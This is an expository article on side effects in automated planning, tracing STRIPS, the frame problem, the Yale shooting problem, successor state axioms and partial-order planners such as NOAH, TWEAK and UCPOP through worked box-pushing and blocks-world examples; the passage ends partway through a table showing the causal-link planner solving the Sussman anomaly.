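# Side effects in automated planning, from the frame problem to multi-agent systems

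## Actions, plans and what counts as a side effect

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can work out, before it acts, which actions will achieve a goal. Carrying out a plan usually changes more than the goal requires, and researchers call the extra changes side effects. Many side effects don't matter to anyone, but others ruin the plan or damage something that people nearby care about. Since 1969, researchers in logic and planning have looked for ways to predict and prevent such changes.

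*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box from location L1 to location L2 as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything that affects speed, such as how the box moves and how long a push takes. The designers overlooked the box's effect on a rug, because the rug has nothing to do with the task. The quickest route crosses the rug, so the robot dirties the rug while correctly following the route it computed.

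The robot's plan was the best possible under its model, so the planning was not at fault. We need a few definitions to locate the problem more exactly.

### States, actions and plans

A state describes the world at one moment. In classical planning, the simplest kind, a state consists of fluents, which are facts that actions can make true or false, such as "the box is at L1". The planner keeps a list of the fluents that are true and treats all others as false. A goal is a set of fluents that must be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where those fluents are true. If each action has a cost, such as the time it takes, an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost.

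This picture rests on several assumptions, which Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) set out in the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*. There are finitely many states and actions. Nothing changes unless the robot acts, every action has a single predictable outcome, and the robot always knows the current state. Time is only a succession of states. Few if any real environments meet all these conditions, as the textbook acknowledges, but models of this kind are much easier to build and use than the alternatives. They also make side effects easier to identify, because the robot causes every difference between the first state and the last.

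The usual notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program meant for a robot that moved about and rearranged objects. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described it in a technical note before they had finished implementing it, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence the following year. They described each action by its preconditions, a delete list of facts that stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. Their program stored a state as a set of logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check preconditions. Later versions mostly keep just the set of true fluents, and in that form the effect of an action fits on one line, given here as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write it:

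δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), if Pre(a) ⊆ s; otherwise undefined.

Applying action a in the current state s produces the state δ(s, a). If all the action's preconditions are in s, the planner removes the fluents on the action's delete list, adds those on its add list and keeps the rest. Keeping the rest was the STRIPS answer to the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action does not change without listing every case.

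Now put the box in a very small room. L1, the rug and L2 are three squares in a row, and a second row of three bare squares runs alongside. The box can go straight across the rug in two pushes, or around it in four. Call the rug's square M. The initial state is

{At(box, L1), AtRobot(L1), Clean(rug)}

and the goal is {At(box, L2)}. Pushing was one of the two actions in the 1970 note, and its description carries over almost unchanged:

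push(box, L1, M)
- Preconditions: At(box, L1), AtRobot(L1)
- Delete: At(box, L1), AtRobot(L1)
- Add: At(box, M), AtRobot(M)

Both preconditions are in the initial state, so the action is possible. Removing the two deleted fluents leaves only Clean(rug), and adding the two new ones gives {At(box, M), AtRobot(M), Clean(rug)}. A second push, from M to L2, gives {At(box, L2), AtRobot(L2), Clean(rug)}. The goal holds after two pushes, and no shorter plan exists.

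In the model's final state the rug is still clean, although nobody listed that as an effect of pushing a box over a rug. It follows from the rule that anything an action's description leaves out stays as it was. This rule keeps descriptions short, but it also turns every omission into a definite and sometimes false prediction that nothing changes.

The goal is a separate problem because any state that contains At(box, L2) satisfies it, whatever else is true. With n fluents in the model and k of them in the goal, 2^(n−k) combinations satisfy the goal, which is more than 500 million for 30 fluents and a goal of one. Many of these are impossible, such as those with a box in two places at once, but the planner ranks the possible ones only by the cost of the plans that reach them.

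### Chance, policies and expected reward

A robot may slip while carrying out an action, and a model with one outcome per action cannot represent that. The standard tool for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking a in s. A negative reward acts as a penalty.

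Suppose one push in ten fails because the robot slips, and the box stays where it is. Every push takes one unit of time, so its reward is −1. The two-push plan from the deterministic room now gets the box to L2 only 81% of the time, since both pushes have to succeed. The robot needs a policy instead, which is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. An example is "If the box is at L1, push it to M; if it is at M, push it to L2." A robot following this policy pushes again after a slip.

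The expected reward of a policy is the total it would collect on average over many runs from the same start. Moving the box one square takes 1/0.9 pushes on average, about 1.11, so the policy that crosses the rug has an expected reward of about −2.22, while the policy that goes around has about −4.44. Crossing the rug is still optimal. For larger problems planners compute the same quantity, written V, state by state:

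V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where π(s) is the action that the policy gives in s, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1) and a value of 0 once the box has arrived, the equation for the rug square reads V(M) = −1 + 0.1 V(M) + 0.9 × 0, which gives −1.11 again.

Side effects can also occur by chance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot that occasionally slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in 20% of the slips. With a slip rate of one in ten, each push has a 2% chance of scratching the wall. If a wall runs along both routes, the robot leaves about 0.04 scratches per trip when it crosses the rug and about 0.09 when it goes around, so avoiding the rug roughly doubles the expected damage to the wall. The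 designers would have had a reason to model the slips, because they delay the robot, but no such reason to model the scratches.

### Three senses of "side effect"

The literature uses the term, or ideas close to it, for rather different things. The box-pushing robot can produce all of them.

Suppose first that the robot's charger stands at L1, and that the goal is to have the box at L2 and the robot at L1. The robot starts at L1, so half of the goal already holds. A planner that treats this half as done and turns to the box will choose two pushes, and the first push deletes AtRobot(L1). The plan then needs another step to bring the robot back from the other end of the room. Planning researchers call it clobbering when one step undoes a condition that another step or the goal needs. Here the damage is to the robot's own plan, and the planner can foresee it because the lost fluent is on the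 delete list. The planner still has to choose and order the steps so that each condition holds when it is needed.

An indirect effect is harder to foresee. Suppose someone has left a cup on the box. When the robot pushes the box, the cup moves too, but the description of the push includes only the box and the robot, so in the model the cup stays at L1. The designer could add the cup to the lists, but the next box may have a lamp on it, or several cups, or nothing. Nilsson and Fikes had already met a mild form of this problem. Their program could derive from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, and moving one box made the derived fact false although it was on no delete list. They therefore separated primitive facts, such as positions, from derived ones, and required each derived fact to carry a record of the primitive facts it depended on. Deleting any of those primitive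 facts also deleted the derived one. This works for adjacency, which follows from the positions, but not for the cup, because its position is a separate primitive fact that the push does not delete.

The dirty rug is an example of a change that the goal did not require and that somebody minds. Klassen and colleagues count any change that results from a plan as a side effect if the goal did not explicitly prescribe it. By that definition, even the robot's harmless move from L1 to L2 is a side effect, so a further judgement is needed about which changes matter. The robot cannot make this judgement from observation alone. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* points out that the robot may observe the scratch on the wall without knowing that it is undesirable. How much people mind a side effect also depends on the alternatives. Saisubramanian and colleagues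 note that an owner might accept some dirt if avoiding the rug made the job take ten times as long. In their box-pushing experiments, every action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box over a surface carries either no penalty or a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect or 10 for a severe one.

The same dirty rug can fall under any of these headings, depending on what the designers put in the model. If they included no fluent for the rug's cleanliness, the planner cannot represent the damage, and nobody can state a goal that forbids it. Klassen and colleagues suspect that researchers in classical planning paid so little attention to incomplete objectives because people typically wrote the models by hand for specific tasks and included no symbols for most side effects.

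The model may instead have the fluent Clean(rug), but the push does not delete it, as in the small room above. As with the cup, an effect is missing from the action's description. The owner can now add Clean(rug) to the goal, but the planner will still choose the two pushes across the rug because they leave it clean in the model.

The longer goal changes the robot's behaviour only if the push onto M has Clean(rug) on its delete list. The planner then rejects the direct route and takes the four pushes around the rug. With the added goal, crossing the rug is a case of clobbering, which a planner can handle by the same methods as the charger. If the rug covers the entire floor, as in a variant that *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) considers, every plan that moves the box dirties the rug, so no plan can both deliver the box and keep the rug clean.

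It therefore matters whether the objective or the model is incomplete. Klassen and colleagues consider only side effects that come from an incomplete objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues study robots whose models are incomplete, and use "negative side effect" only for undesired effects that the model leaves out. They regard some incompleteness as inevitable, partly because of two old problems in logic. The ramification problem is to derive the indirect effects of an action from general laws. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions on which an action's success depends. Specifying a longer goal would not solve either problem.

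Planning researchers worked on clobbering mainly from 1971 to the early 1990s. Logicians concentrated on indirect effects from 1987 into the 2000s. For almost two decades before that, the main question had been what an action leaves unchanged. Research on changes that somebody minds began last. The first planners instructed not to disturb the world date from 1994, and most of the work has appeared since 2016.

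## The frame problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged, 1969 to 1991

In STRIPS, any fact that an action's description doesn't mention stays the same. Ordinary logic has no such rule, and a year before the first description of STRIPS, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) found out how much work its absence causes. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, they wanted a program to decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. They proposed a version of the situation calculus, which McCarthy had introduced in 1963.

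### The situation calculus

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program works with a limited number of facts about it. McCarthy and Hayes expressed these facts as fluents, which are functions of situations. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. When there is only one robot, the function result(a, s) gives the situation that results when the robot carries out action a in situation s.

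Results can be nested. If s₀ is the initial situation in the small room with the rug, the situation after the first push is result(push(box, L1, M), s₀), and the situation after the second is result(push(box, M, L2), result(push(box, L1, M), s₀)). To show that the plan works, the program has to prove that the box is at L2 in the final situation.

For that it needs an effect axiom, a general law about what an action brings about. McCarthy and Hayes gave one for opening a safe with a key. The corresponding axiom for pushing the box from a square x to a neighbouring square y is

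At(box, x, s) ∧ AtRobot(x, s) → At(box, y, result(push(box, x, y), s)),

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". A similar axiom puts the robot at y. With these two axioms, the program can prove that the box reaches M and then L2.

If the axioms state only how a push changes the box's position, the planner can prove nothing about the rug or anything else in the room after the push. In some worlds that satisfy the axioms, the wall turns green when the robot pushes the box.

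McCarthy and Hayes noticed the gap in a proof about a telephone call, in which one person looks up another's number in the phone book and then dials it. They wrote down the effects of looking up a number and dialling it, and assumed that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home. The proof failed because no axiom guaranteed that both facts would still be true after the caller looked up the number. They added both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers, and admitted that the repair was ad hoc.

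### Counting the frame axioms

An axiom of this kind, by which an action leaves a fluent alone, is a frame axiom. If the room has a lamp and a coloured wall, pushing the box requires at least these three:

- LampOn(s) → LampOn(result(push(box, x, y), s))
- Colour(wall, c, s) → Colour(wall, c, result(push(box, x, y), s))
- Clean(rug, s) ∧ y ≠ M → Clean(rug, result(push(box, x, y), s))

The third has an exception because a push onto M dirties the rug. Each action needs its own axiom about the wall and another about the lamp, because a shorter, general axiom that walls keep their colour would become false as soon as the robot could paint.

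McCarthy and Hayes wrote that n actions and m fluents could require up to mn frame axioms, each stating that one action leaves one fluent unchanged. With 100 actions and 200 fluents, there are 20,000 action-fluent pairs. If every action changes five fluents, 500 pairs are effects and the other 19,500 need frame axioms. Adding one fluent, such as whether the window is open, can require another 100 axioms.

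McCarthy and Hayes suggested two possible solutions, and researchers later tried both. The first was to group fluents into a "frame", describe an action by the fluents in the frame that it changes, and presume that the rest stay the same. They compared this to an assignment statement in a programming language, which gives one variable a new value and leaves the others alone. The second was to add an operator for what normally happens, so that a program could draw a conclusion unless its stored information contradicted that conclusion. They warned that the second idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

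### What the STRIPS assumption saves and what it costs

STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the formulas on its add and delete lists. If each of 100 actions changes five fluents, the designers write 500 entries on these lists and no frame axioms. Nilsson and Fikes intended the program for world models with many formulas, which would have needed the most frame axioms. The assumption also saves computing time, because the program keeps every unlisted formula without having to prove again that it still holds.

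The saving depends on the lists being complete. In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example much like the cup on the box. If the description of carrying a plate mentions only the plate, then in the model the turkey on it stays in the kitchen. A designer can patch the description of carrying, or of plates, but Dennett expected each patch to create other problems.

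If a frame axiom is missing, the program may fail to prove that a workable plan would succeed, and the designer sees that it produced no plan. If an effect is missing in STRIPS, the planner can still produce a plan, so the designer may not discover the mistake until the robot has dirtied the rug.

Logicians were also dissatisfied with STRIPS because it builds persistence into the procedure that updates the state. They wanted to state persistence as a law that a program could reason from, as it does from an effect axiom.

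### Minimizing abnormality

Such a law would state roughly that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why classical logic cannot express it. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. But a program that concludes that a moved object keeps its colour must be able to withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the object landed in a pot of paint.

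Around 1980 researchers developed several non-monotonic logics for reasoning of this kind. McCarthy's was circumscription. He applied it to the frame problem with a single axiom, which Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, write as

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s)).

T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and ¬ means "not". AB(f, e, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to event e in s, so e may stop f from being true. A true fact therefore stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

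This replaces the frame axioms only if the program may assume that facts are normal, which circumscription allows. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is a complete description of how things could be in which every axiom is true. A model is minimal if every other model that lacks one of its abnormalities has a new one. The program accepts a conclusion if it holds in all the minimal models. The hope was that these would be the models in which nothing changes without a reason.

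### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale University, tested the hope on a very small story. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person. They used four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the initial situation, S0.
2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, the person is dead after a shot, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
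4. Normal facts persist through normal events, as in the axiom above.

Waiting stands for a period in which nothing of interest happens, and no axiom gives it any effect. S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. In one minimal model the person is dead in S3, as everyone expects, but Hanks and McDermott found a second minimal model.

| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
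|---|---|---|
| S0 | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| Only abnormality | being alive, with respect to the shot | being loaded, with respect to the wait |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Circumscription seems designed to exclude this kind of unexplained change, yet the model is minimal. If a model had no abnormality at any of the three steps, the gun would be loaded in S1 by axiom 2 and still loaded in S2 by axiom 4. Axiom 3 would then make being alive abnormal with respect to the shot, which is a contradiction. Every model therefore has at least one abnormality across the three steps. Both models in the table have exactly one, so both are minimal.

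Since both models are minimal, the program can conclude only what is true in both. It can prove that the person is alive and the gun loaded in S1, and that the person is still alive in S2. It can prove only that the person is alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to invent, and in a different formalism for time.

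Hanks and McDermott traced the trouble to the order in which someone makes the assumptions. Someone who starts in S0 and works forward, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens if possible, concludes that the gun stays loaded and the person dies. Someone who works backward from the shot first assumes that the person survives it, as would be normal, and concludes that the gun was not loaded, so something abnormal must have happened during the wait. Circumscription prefers one set of abnormalities to another only when the other set contains it. Neither of these sets contains the other, so circumscription does not favor the forward order.

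Two repairs had already been proposed. Yoav Shoham's logic preferred models whose abnormalities come as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz generalized circumscription so that the user could specify which abnormalities to minimize first. Hanks and McDermott accepted that these handled the example but thought they gave up the original ambition. If somebody has to work out which models to prefer for each kind of problem, that preference is the real theory, and the logic is only a notation for it. Preferring late changes is also not always right. If several years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

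Hanks and McDermott published a revised version of the paper as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). So many replies appeared that Baker and Ginsberg began theirs, *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), by wondering what another one could contribute. They proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

### One axiom for each fluent

Another approach was to state which actions could have produced a given change. Andrew Haas suggested this in 1987, and Lenhart Schubert repeats an example in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*: if the robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, the action was putting it down. Painting a wall is a different action, so a robot that was holding the object before painting is still holding it afterwards. This one axiom replaces a separate frame axiom for every other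 action, and it stays within classical logic.

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gave this idea its standard form, the successor state axiom. The derivation is short enough to carry out in full for the rug. Suppose that pushing the box onto M makes the rug dirty and washing the rug makes it clean. These are two effect axioms:

- If a is a push onto M, the rug is not clean after a.
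- If a is washing the rug, the rug is clean after a.

Now add the assumption that the rug's state has no other causes:

- If the rug was clean before a and is not clean after it, a was a push onto M.
- If the rug was not clean before a and is clean after it, a was washing the rug.

Take a situation in which the rug is clean after a. If it was not clean before, a was washing, by the last statement. If it was clean before, a may also have been washing, but it cannot have been a push onto M, by the first. In the other direction, the rug is certainly clean after washing. If it was clean before and a was not a push onto M, it is still clean, by the third statement. The four statements therefore combine into one:

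Clean(rug, result(a, s)) ↔ a = wash(rug) ∨ [Clean(rug, s) ∧ ¬PushOnto(a, M)],

where ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", and PushOnto(a, M) abbreviates "a is a push of the box onto M". The axiom applies to every action a that is possible in s. It follows that the rug is dirty after the two pushes across it and clean after the four pushes around it, and the proof uses no frame axioms.

With 200 fluents and 100 actions, there are 200 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 100 precondition axioms, one for each action. That makes 300 axioms instead of up to 20,000. Each successor state axiom is short because it mentions only the actions that affect its fluent. If every action changes five fluents, each of these axioms mentions two and a half actions on average. The program must also assume that actions with different names are different, because otherwise it could not rule out that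 painting and washing are the same action.

Successor state axioms also rule out the unwanted model of the Yale shooting problem. No event in that story unloads the gun, so by its axiom the gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was loading or the gun was already loaded. The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills the victim.

Reiter's solution, subtitled "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", requires the designer to know all the direct causes of each change. A designer who hasn't noticed that pushing the box dirties the rug will write an axiom saying that the rug is clean if it was clean before or the robot has just washed it. The program then proves that the rug stays clean when the robot pushes the box, which is the same false prediction that STRIPS made. A designer who later learns of the effect must rewrite the axiom, because adding the new fact to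 the old axiom produces a contradiction. The designer now assumes that nothing else matters when writing the axiom, whereas previously the program assumed it while reasoning.

There must also be no indirect effects, such as the movement of the cup when the robot pushes the box underneath it.

Even with shorter descriptions, prediction still took a lot of computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the representational frame problem, but distinguishes this from the inferential frame problem. To predict the state after an action, a program applies an axiom for each fluent whose value it needs, including those that have not changed. For 200 fluents and a plan of ten steps, it applies axioms 2,000 times. A STRIPS update changes only the listed fluents, and Thielscher developed axioms that save computation in a similar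 way within classical logic.

### Dennett's robots

Dennett used "frame problem" more broadly than McCarthy and Hayes had, and he apologized to them for it. His essay begins with a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, which R1 pulls out of the room to get the battery. R1 has in its memory that the bomb is on the wagon but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb destroys R1.

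The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about the number of times the wheels will turn. A third robot, R2D1, has a method for marking consequences as irrelevant, but the bomb goes off while it is still adding to its list of things to ignore.

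R1's failure resembles what happens when a STRIPS description is incomplete. R1D1 fails differently, because every statement it proves is true. Dennett argued that better knowledge of the world would not have helped it. He imagined giving the robot the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon as it moves. The robot would still have to find that item among all the others in time. Using a passage from Marvin Minsky, he also argued that extra axioms about relevance don't help, because in a deductive system they only add theorems about what is irrelevant.

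Whether the logical solutions solve the frame problem depends partly on how it is defined. McCarthy defined it narrowly in a draft workshop abstract, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), as avoiding the need to state all the fluents that an action doesn't change. Shanahan considers that problem more or less solved, and his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the wider problem as a separate question about relevance.

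Jerry Fodor thought the wider problem ruled out any computational account of how people form beliefs. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the position of the cup, and perhaps of a spoon inside the cup. Fodor held that no one can set a limit in advance on what else might matter. Hubert Dreyfus added that rules for relevance depend on context, so a program needs further rules to recognize the context, and more rules to apply those, without end. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, discusses Dreyfus's view that the problem arises partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour.

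McDermott replied that people miss consequences as well, so a robot doesn't have to foresee everything. This is a fair answer to a demand for perfection, but it doesn't explain where the robot should stop looking, which was Fodor's question. Dennett was more open to the new logics and thought they might be part of a solution, but he doubted that they described how people think. He compared them to wheels, which are excellent engineering but are not found on any large animal.

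The dispute is less serious for automated planning than it sounds. Reiter's method starts from a list of fluents and their causes, so whoever wrote the list has already decided what may be relevant. A planner with a fixed list of 200 fluents can check them all. The difficulty returns when something outside the list matters where the robot works, because no improvement in the logic will reveal it.

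### Predicting a change and objecting to it

Even with a complete list and a perfect prediction, a robot has no reason to avoid damage that doesn't affect its goal. A program that has proved that the two-push plan dirties the rug will still choose that plan, because the goal mentions only the box. In Dennett's story, R1 was trying to save its battery, so a robot that predicted the explosion would have had grounds to reject the plan. A correct prediction that the wagon would run over somebody's rug on the way out would not have changed the plan.

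In circumscription, "minimizing change" means selecting among accounts of what happens during a fixed series of events, such as loading, waiting and shooting. Circumscription does not compare shooting with leaving the gun alone, as an agent would have to do to disturb as little as possible. Such an agent would also need to know which changes matter, whereas circumscription counts the person's death and the gun's unexplained unloading in the Yale shooting problem as one abnormality each.

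## Planners that undid their own work, and how this was prevented, 1971 to 1992

Some changes undo what a planner's own plan needs, so the planner has a reason to reject them even without information about what matters in the world. STRIPS could predict such changes whenever its delete lists were complete, but it and its first successors worked on goals one at a time, and achieving one goal could undo another. Gupta and Nau (1992) call this a deleted-condition interaction.

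### The Sussman anomaly

Researchers mostly studied the problem in the blocks world, where a robot moves blocks on a table, one at a time. The robot can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. It can put the block on the table, which always has room, or on another block with nothing on it.

Three blocks are enough for the best-known example. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If Clear(x) means that nothing is on block x, the initial state is

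{On(C, A), On(A, Table), On(B, Table), Clear(B), Clear(C)}

and the goal is {On(A, B), On(B, C)}. Three actions achieve it, in this order:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | On(C, A), Clear(C) | On(C, A) | On(C, Table), Clear(A) |
| B onto C | On(B, Table), Clear(B), Clear(C) | On(B, Table), Clear(C) | On(B, C) |
| A onto B | On(A, Table), Clear(A), Clear(B) | On(A, Table), Clear(B) | On(A, B) |

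A planner that finishes one goal before it starts on the other can't find this plan. If it begins with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A onto B. To get B onto C, it has to clear B, so it takes A off again and undoes the goal it has just achieved. It then puts B onto C and A back onto B, for a total of five moves.

The other order is worse and takes seven moves. The planner first puts B onto C, which leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, it has to take B off C and C off A. It then puts A onto B, but B is now on the table instead of on C, so the planner must take A off, put B onto C and put A back.

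Dyer explains in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first and last moves of the three-move plan serve the goal for A, while the middle move serves the goal for B. The planner therefore has to interrupt its work on one goal to achieve the other, and changing the order of the goals doesn't help.

### HACKER and its bugs

Allen Brown discovered the planning problem now called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER could not solve it. In *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, Sussman (1973) studied how a problem solver improves with practice. HACKER kept a library of procedures indexed by the types of problem they solved. If none fitted a new problem, HACKER wrote one, tried it and corrected its mistakes.

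One simple mistake is a missing prerequisite. If HACKER tries to put A on B while C is on A, the attempt fails with an error message that identifies C as the obstacle. HACKER traces the failure back through the procedure and adds a step to remove C.

Sussman's HACKER first treated two goals as independent, so it wrote a procedure for each and ran one after the other. Sussman sorted the resulting failures into types, each with its own repair. In one type, "prerequisite clobbers brother goal", preparing for one goal undoes another. Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the goals are to put A on B and B on C. If HACKER puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. The repair is to achieve the goals in the opposite order, which works here because nothing is on A.

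In the anomaly, C starts on A, and achieving the goals in the opposite order also fails. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, says that HACKER could solve the problem only with what Sussman called a "hack". Chapman identifies the hack as promotion, which means moving a step later in the plan so that it doesn't destroy a condition before another step has used it. In 1974 David Warren and Austin Tate each built a planner that used promotion more systematically.

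### Passing a goal back through the plan

Richard Waldinger generalized the idea in a method he published in 1977. His planner achieved one goal and then protected it, so that no later step could make it false. If the planner could not achieve the second goal at the end of the plan without undoing the first, it tried to achieve the second goal earlier in the plan.

To do this it had to work out what must be true before a step so that a set of goals G is true after it. This calculation is called goal regression. For a STRIPS action a, it is

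Regress(G, a) = Pre(a) ∪ (G \ Add(a)), provided that a deletes nothing in G.

The planner removes the goals on the action's add list and replaces them with the action's preconditions. The other goals must already be true before the action runs. If the action deletes any of the goals, it cannot be the last step.

On the anomaly, Waldinger's method first plans to achieve On(A, B) by moving C to the table and then putting A onto B. Putting B onto C after that would require taking A off B, but On(A, B) is protected. The planner therefore regresses On(B, C) through "A onto B". That step neither adds nor deletes On(B, C), so the goal passes back unchanged, and the planner can try to achieve it between the two steps. B and C are both clear at that point, so the planner inserts "B onto C" there, which completes the plan.

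Regression can also construct the plan from the end. Regressing both goals through "A onto B" gives

{On(B, C), On(A, Table), Clear(A), Clear(B)}.

Regressing these through "B onto C" gives

{On(A, Table), On(B, Table), Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C)},

and a third regression, through "C to the table", replaces Clear(A) with On(C, A). The result is exactly the initial state, so the plan works. If the planner tries "B onto C" as the last step instead, regression requires both On(A, B) and Clear(B) to be true before it, which is impossible. Researchers have since used the same calculation to check whether one agent's actions leave other agents able to carry out their plans.

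### Leaving the order open

The planners described so far kept their steps in a single sequence and changed it when something went wrong. In 1975 Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. The plan under construction was a partial order, in which some steps had to come before others and the rest could happen in any order.

NOAH planned for both goals of the anomaly in parallel. One branch of the plan moved C to the table and then A onto B, and the other moved B onto C. Procedures that Sacerdoti called critics then checked the branches for conflicts. "A onto B" deletes Clear(B), which "B onto C" requires, so "B onto C" has to come first. "B onto C" deletes Clear(C), which the robot needs to move C, so "C to the table" has to come before "B onto C". These two constraints leave only the three-move plan, and NOAH never had to undo anything.

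However, NOAH could not reverse a decision, so it got stuck if a critic chose an order that later turned out to be wrong. Tate's NONLIN, from 1976, could backtrack and try something else. It also kept a table of the conditions its steps needed and the part of the plan over which each had to stay true. Later planners were built around this record.

It was hard to tell when either program could be trusted. Sacerdoti wrote that he had developed NOAH's basic operations "in an ad hoc fashion". Chapman needed a planner for a larger system, so he tried to copy NOAH. After reading Sacerdoti's account four times and writing three misconceived versions, he had a working program but did not know why it worked.

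### Chapman's truth criterion

Chapman's answer was TWEAK, a simpler planner with proofs of its properties. He described it in his 1985 report and a 1987 journal article. The main difficulty was determining whether a fact would be true at a given point in a plan whose steps were not yet fully ordered. Checking every possible order was impractical, since 20 unordered steps can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

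Steps could be incomplete in another way too. A plan might contain a push onto square x, with x still undecided. Chapman called something necessary if it holds in every way of completing the plan, and possible if it holds in at least one. By his truth criterion, a fact p is necessarily true at a given point if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. There is an establisher. At that point or necessarily before it, the initial state or some step necessarily makes p true.
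2. Every possible clobberer has a white knight. If a step might come before the point and might delete p, some other step necessarily comes between them and makes p true again in every case where the clobberer deletes it.

An establisher that comes after the clobberer can itself be the white knight, but some plans need a white knight that might not affect p. Suppose a robot washes the hall rug, pushes a muddy box across rug x, and then washes rug x, and the planner has not yet decided which rug x is. If x is the hall rug, the last step cleans it. If x is another rug, the hall rug stays clean after the first wash. The hall rug ends up clean in both cases, although neither wash alone guarantees it.

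A planner can check the criterion by examining each combination of an establisher, a clobberer and a white knight. A plan with n steps has roughly n³ combinations, or 8,000 for 20 steps. Chapman also used the criterion to construct plans, because each part of it corresponds to a change that would make it true. TWEAK can find or add an establisher, put a clobberer after the point where p has to hold, require the clobberer to affect a different object, or provide a white knight. Since the criterion covers every way in which a fact can be certain, TWEAK has every kind of repair it needs.

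Chapman acknowledged that TWEAK's actions were too simple to represent most domains. Their effects could not depend on the state in which the robot acted, and each action's description had to list every change it made. He also proved that checking whether a fact is true becomes intractable once effects can depend on the state. He took this as evidence that an efficient general-purpose planner with richer actions might be impossible.

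### Causal links

The next planners avoided the calculation. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991) reduced Tate's NONLIN to a short algorithm, usually called SNLP. They pointed out that Tate's procedure did not have to determine whether a condition was guaranteed in every order of an unfinished plan, because it was enough to choose one step to supply the condition and then make sure that nothing interfered.

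A causal link records this choice. The link

B onto C —On(B, C)→ finish

means that the step "B onto C" makes On(B, C) true for the finish, and that On(B, C) must remain true between the two. A threat is any other step that deletes the condition and could still fall within that interval.

Penberthy and Weld (1992), in *UCPOP*, extended the method to actions whose effects depend on the state. Both algorithms begin with two dummy steps: a start, whose effects are the facts of the initial state, and a finish, whose preconditions are the goals. They then repeat a short cycle:

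1. Choose an open condition, which is a precondition or goal that no causal link supports yet. If there are none left, return the plan.
2. Choose a step that makes this condition true. It can be the start, a step already in the plan or a new one. Place it before the step that needs the condition, and add a causal link between them. The preconditions of a new step become open conditions.
3. Find the threats to all the causal links, including threats from the new step to old links.
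4. Order each threatening step either before the link begins (demotion) or after it ends (promotion). If a threat depends on a choice of object that is still open, the planner can also choose so that the step affects something else.
5. If the threatening effect happens only under some condition, UCPOP has another option. It can make that condition false before the step, so that the step no longer has the effect.

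If no repair is possible, the planner backtracks to an earlier choice. The cycle solves the anomaly as follows.

| Open condition | Step that supplies it | Threat and repair |
|---|---|---|
| On(B, C) for the finish | new step, B onto C | none |
| Clear(B) for B onto C | start | none yet |
| On(A, B) for the finish | new step, A onto B | A onto B deletes Clear(B), so it must come after B onto C |
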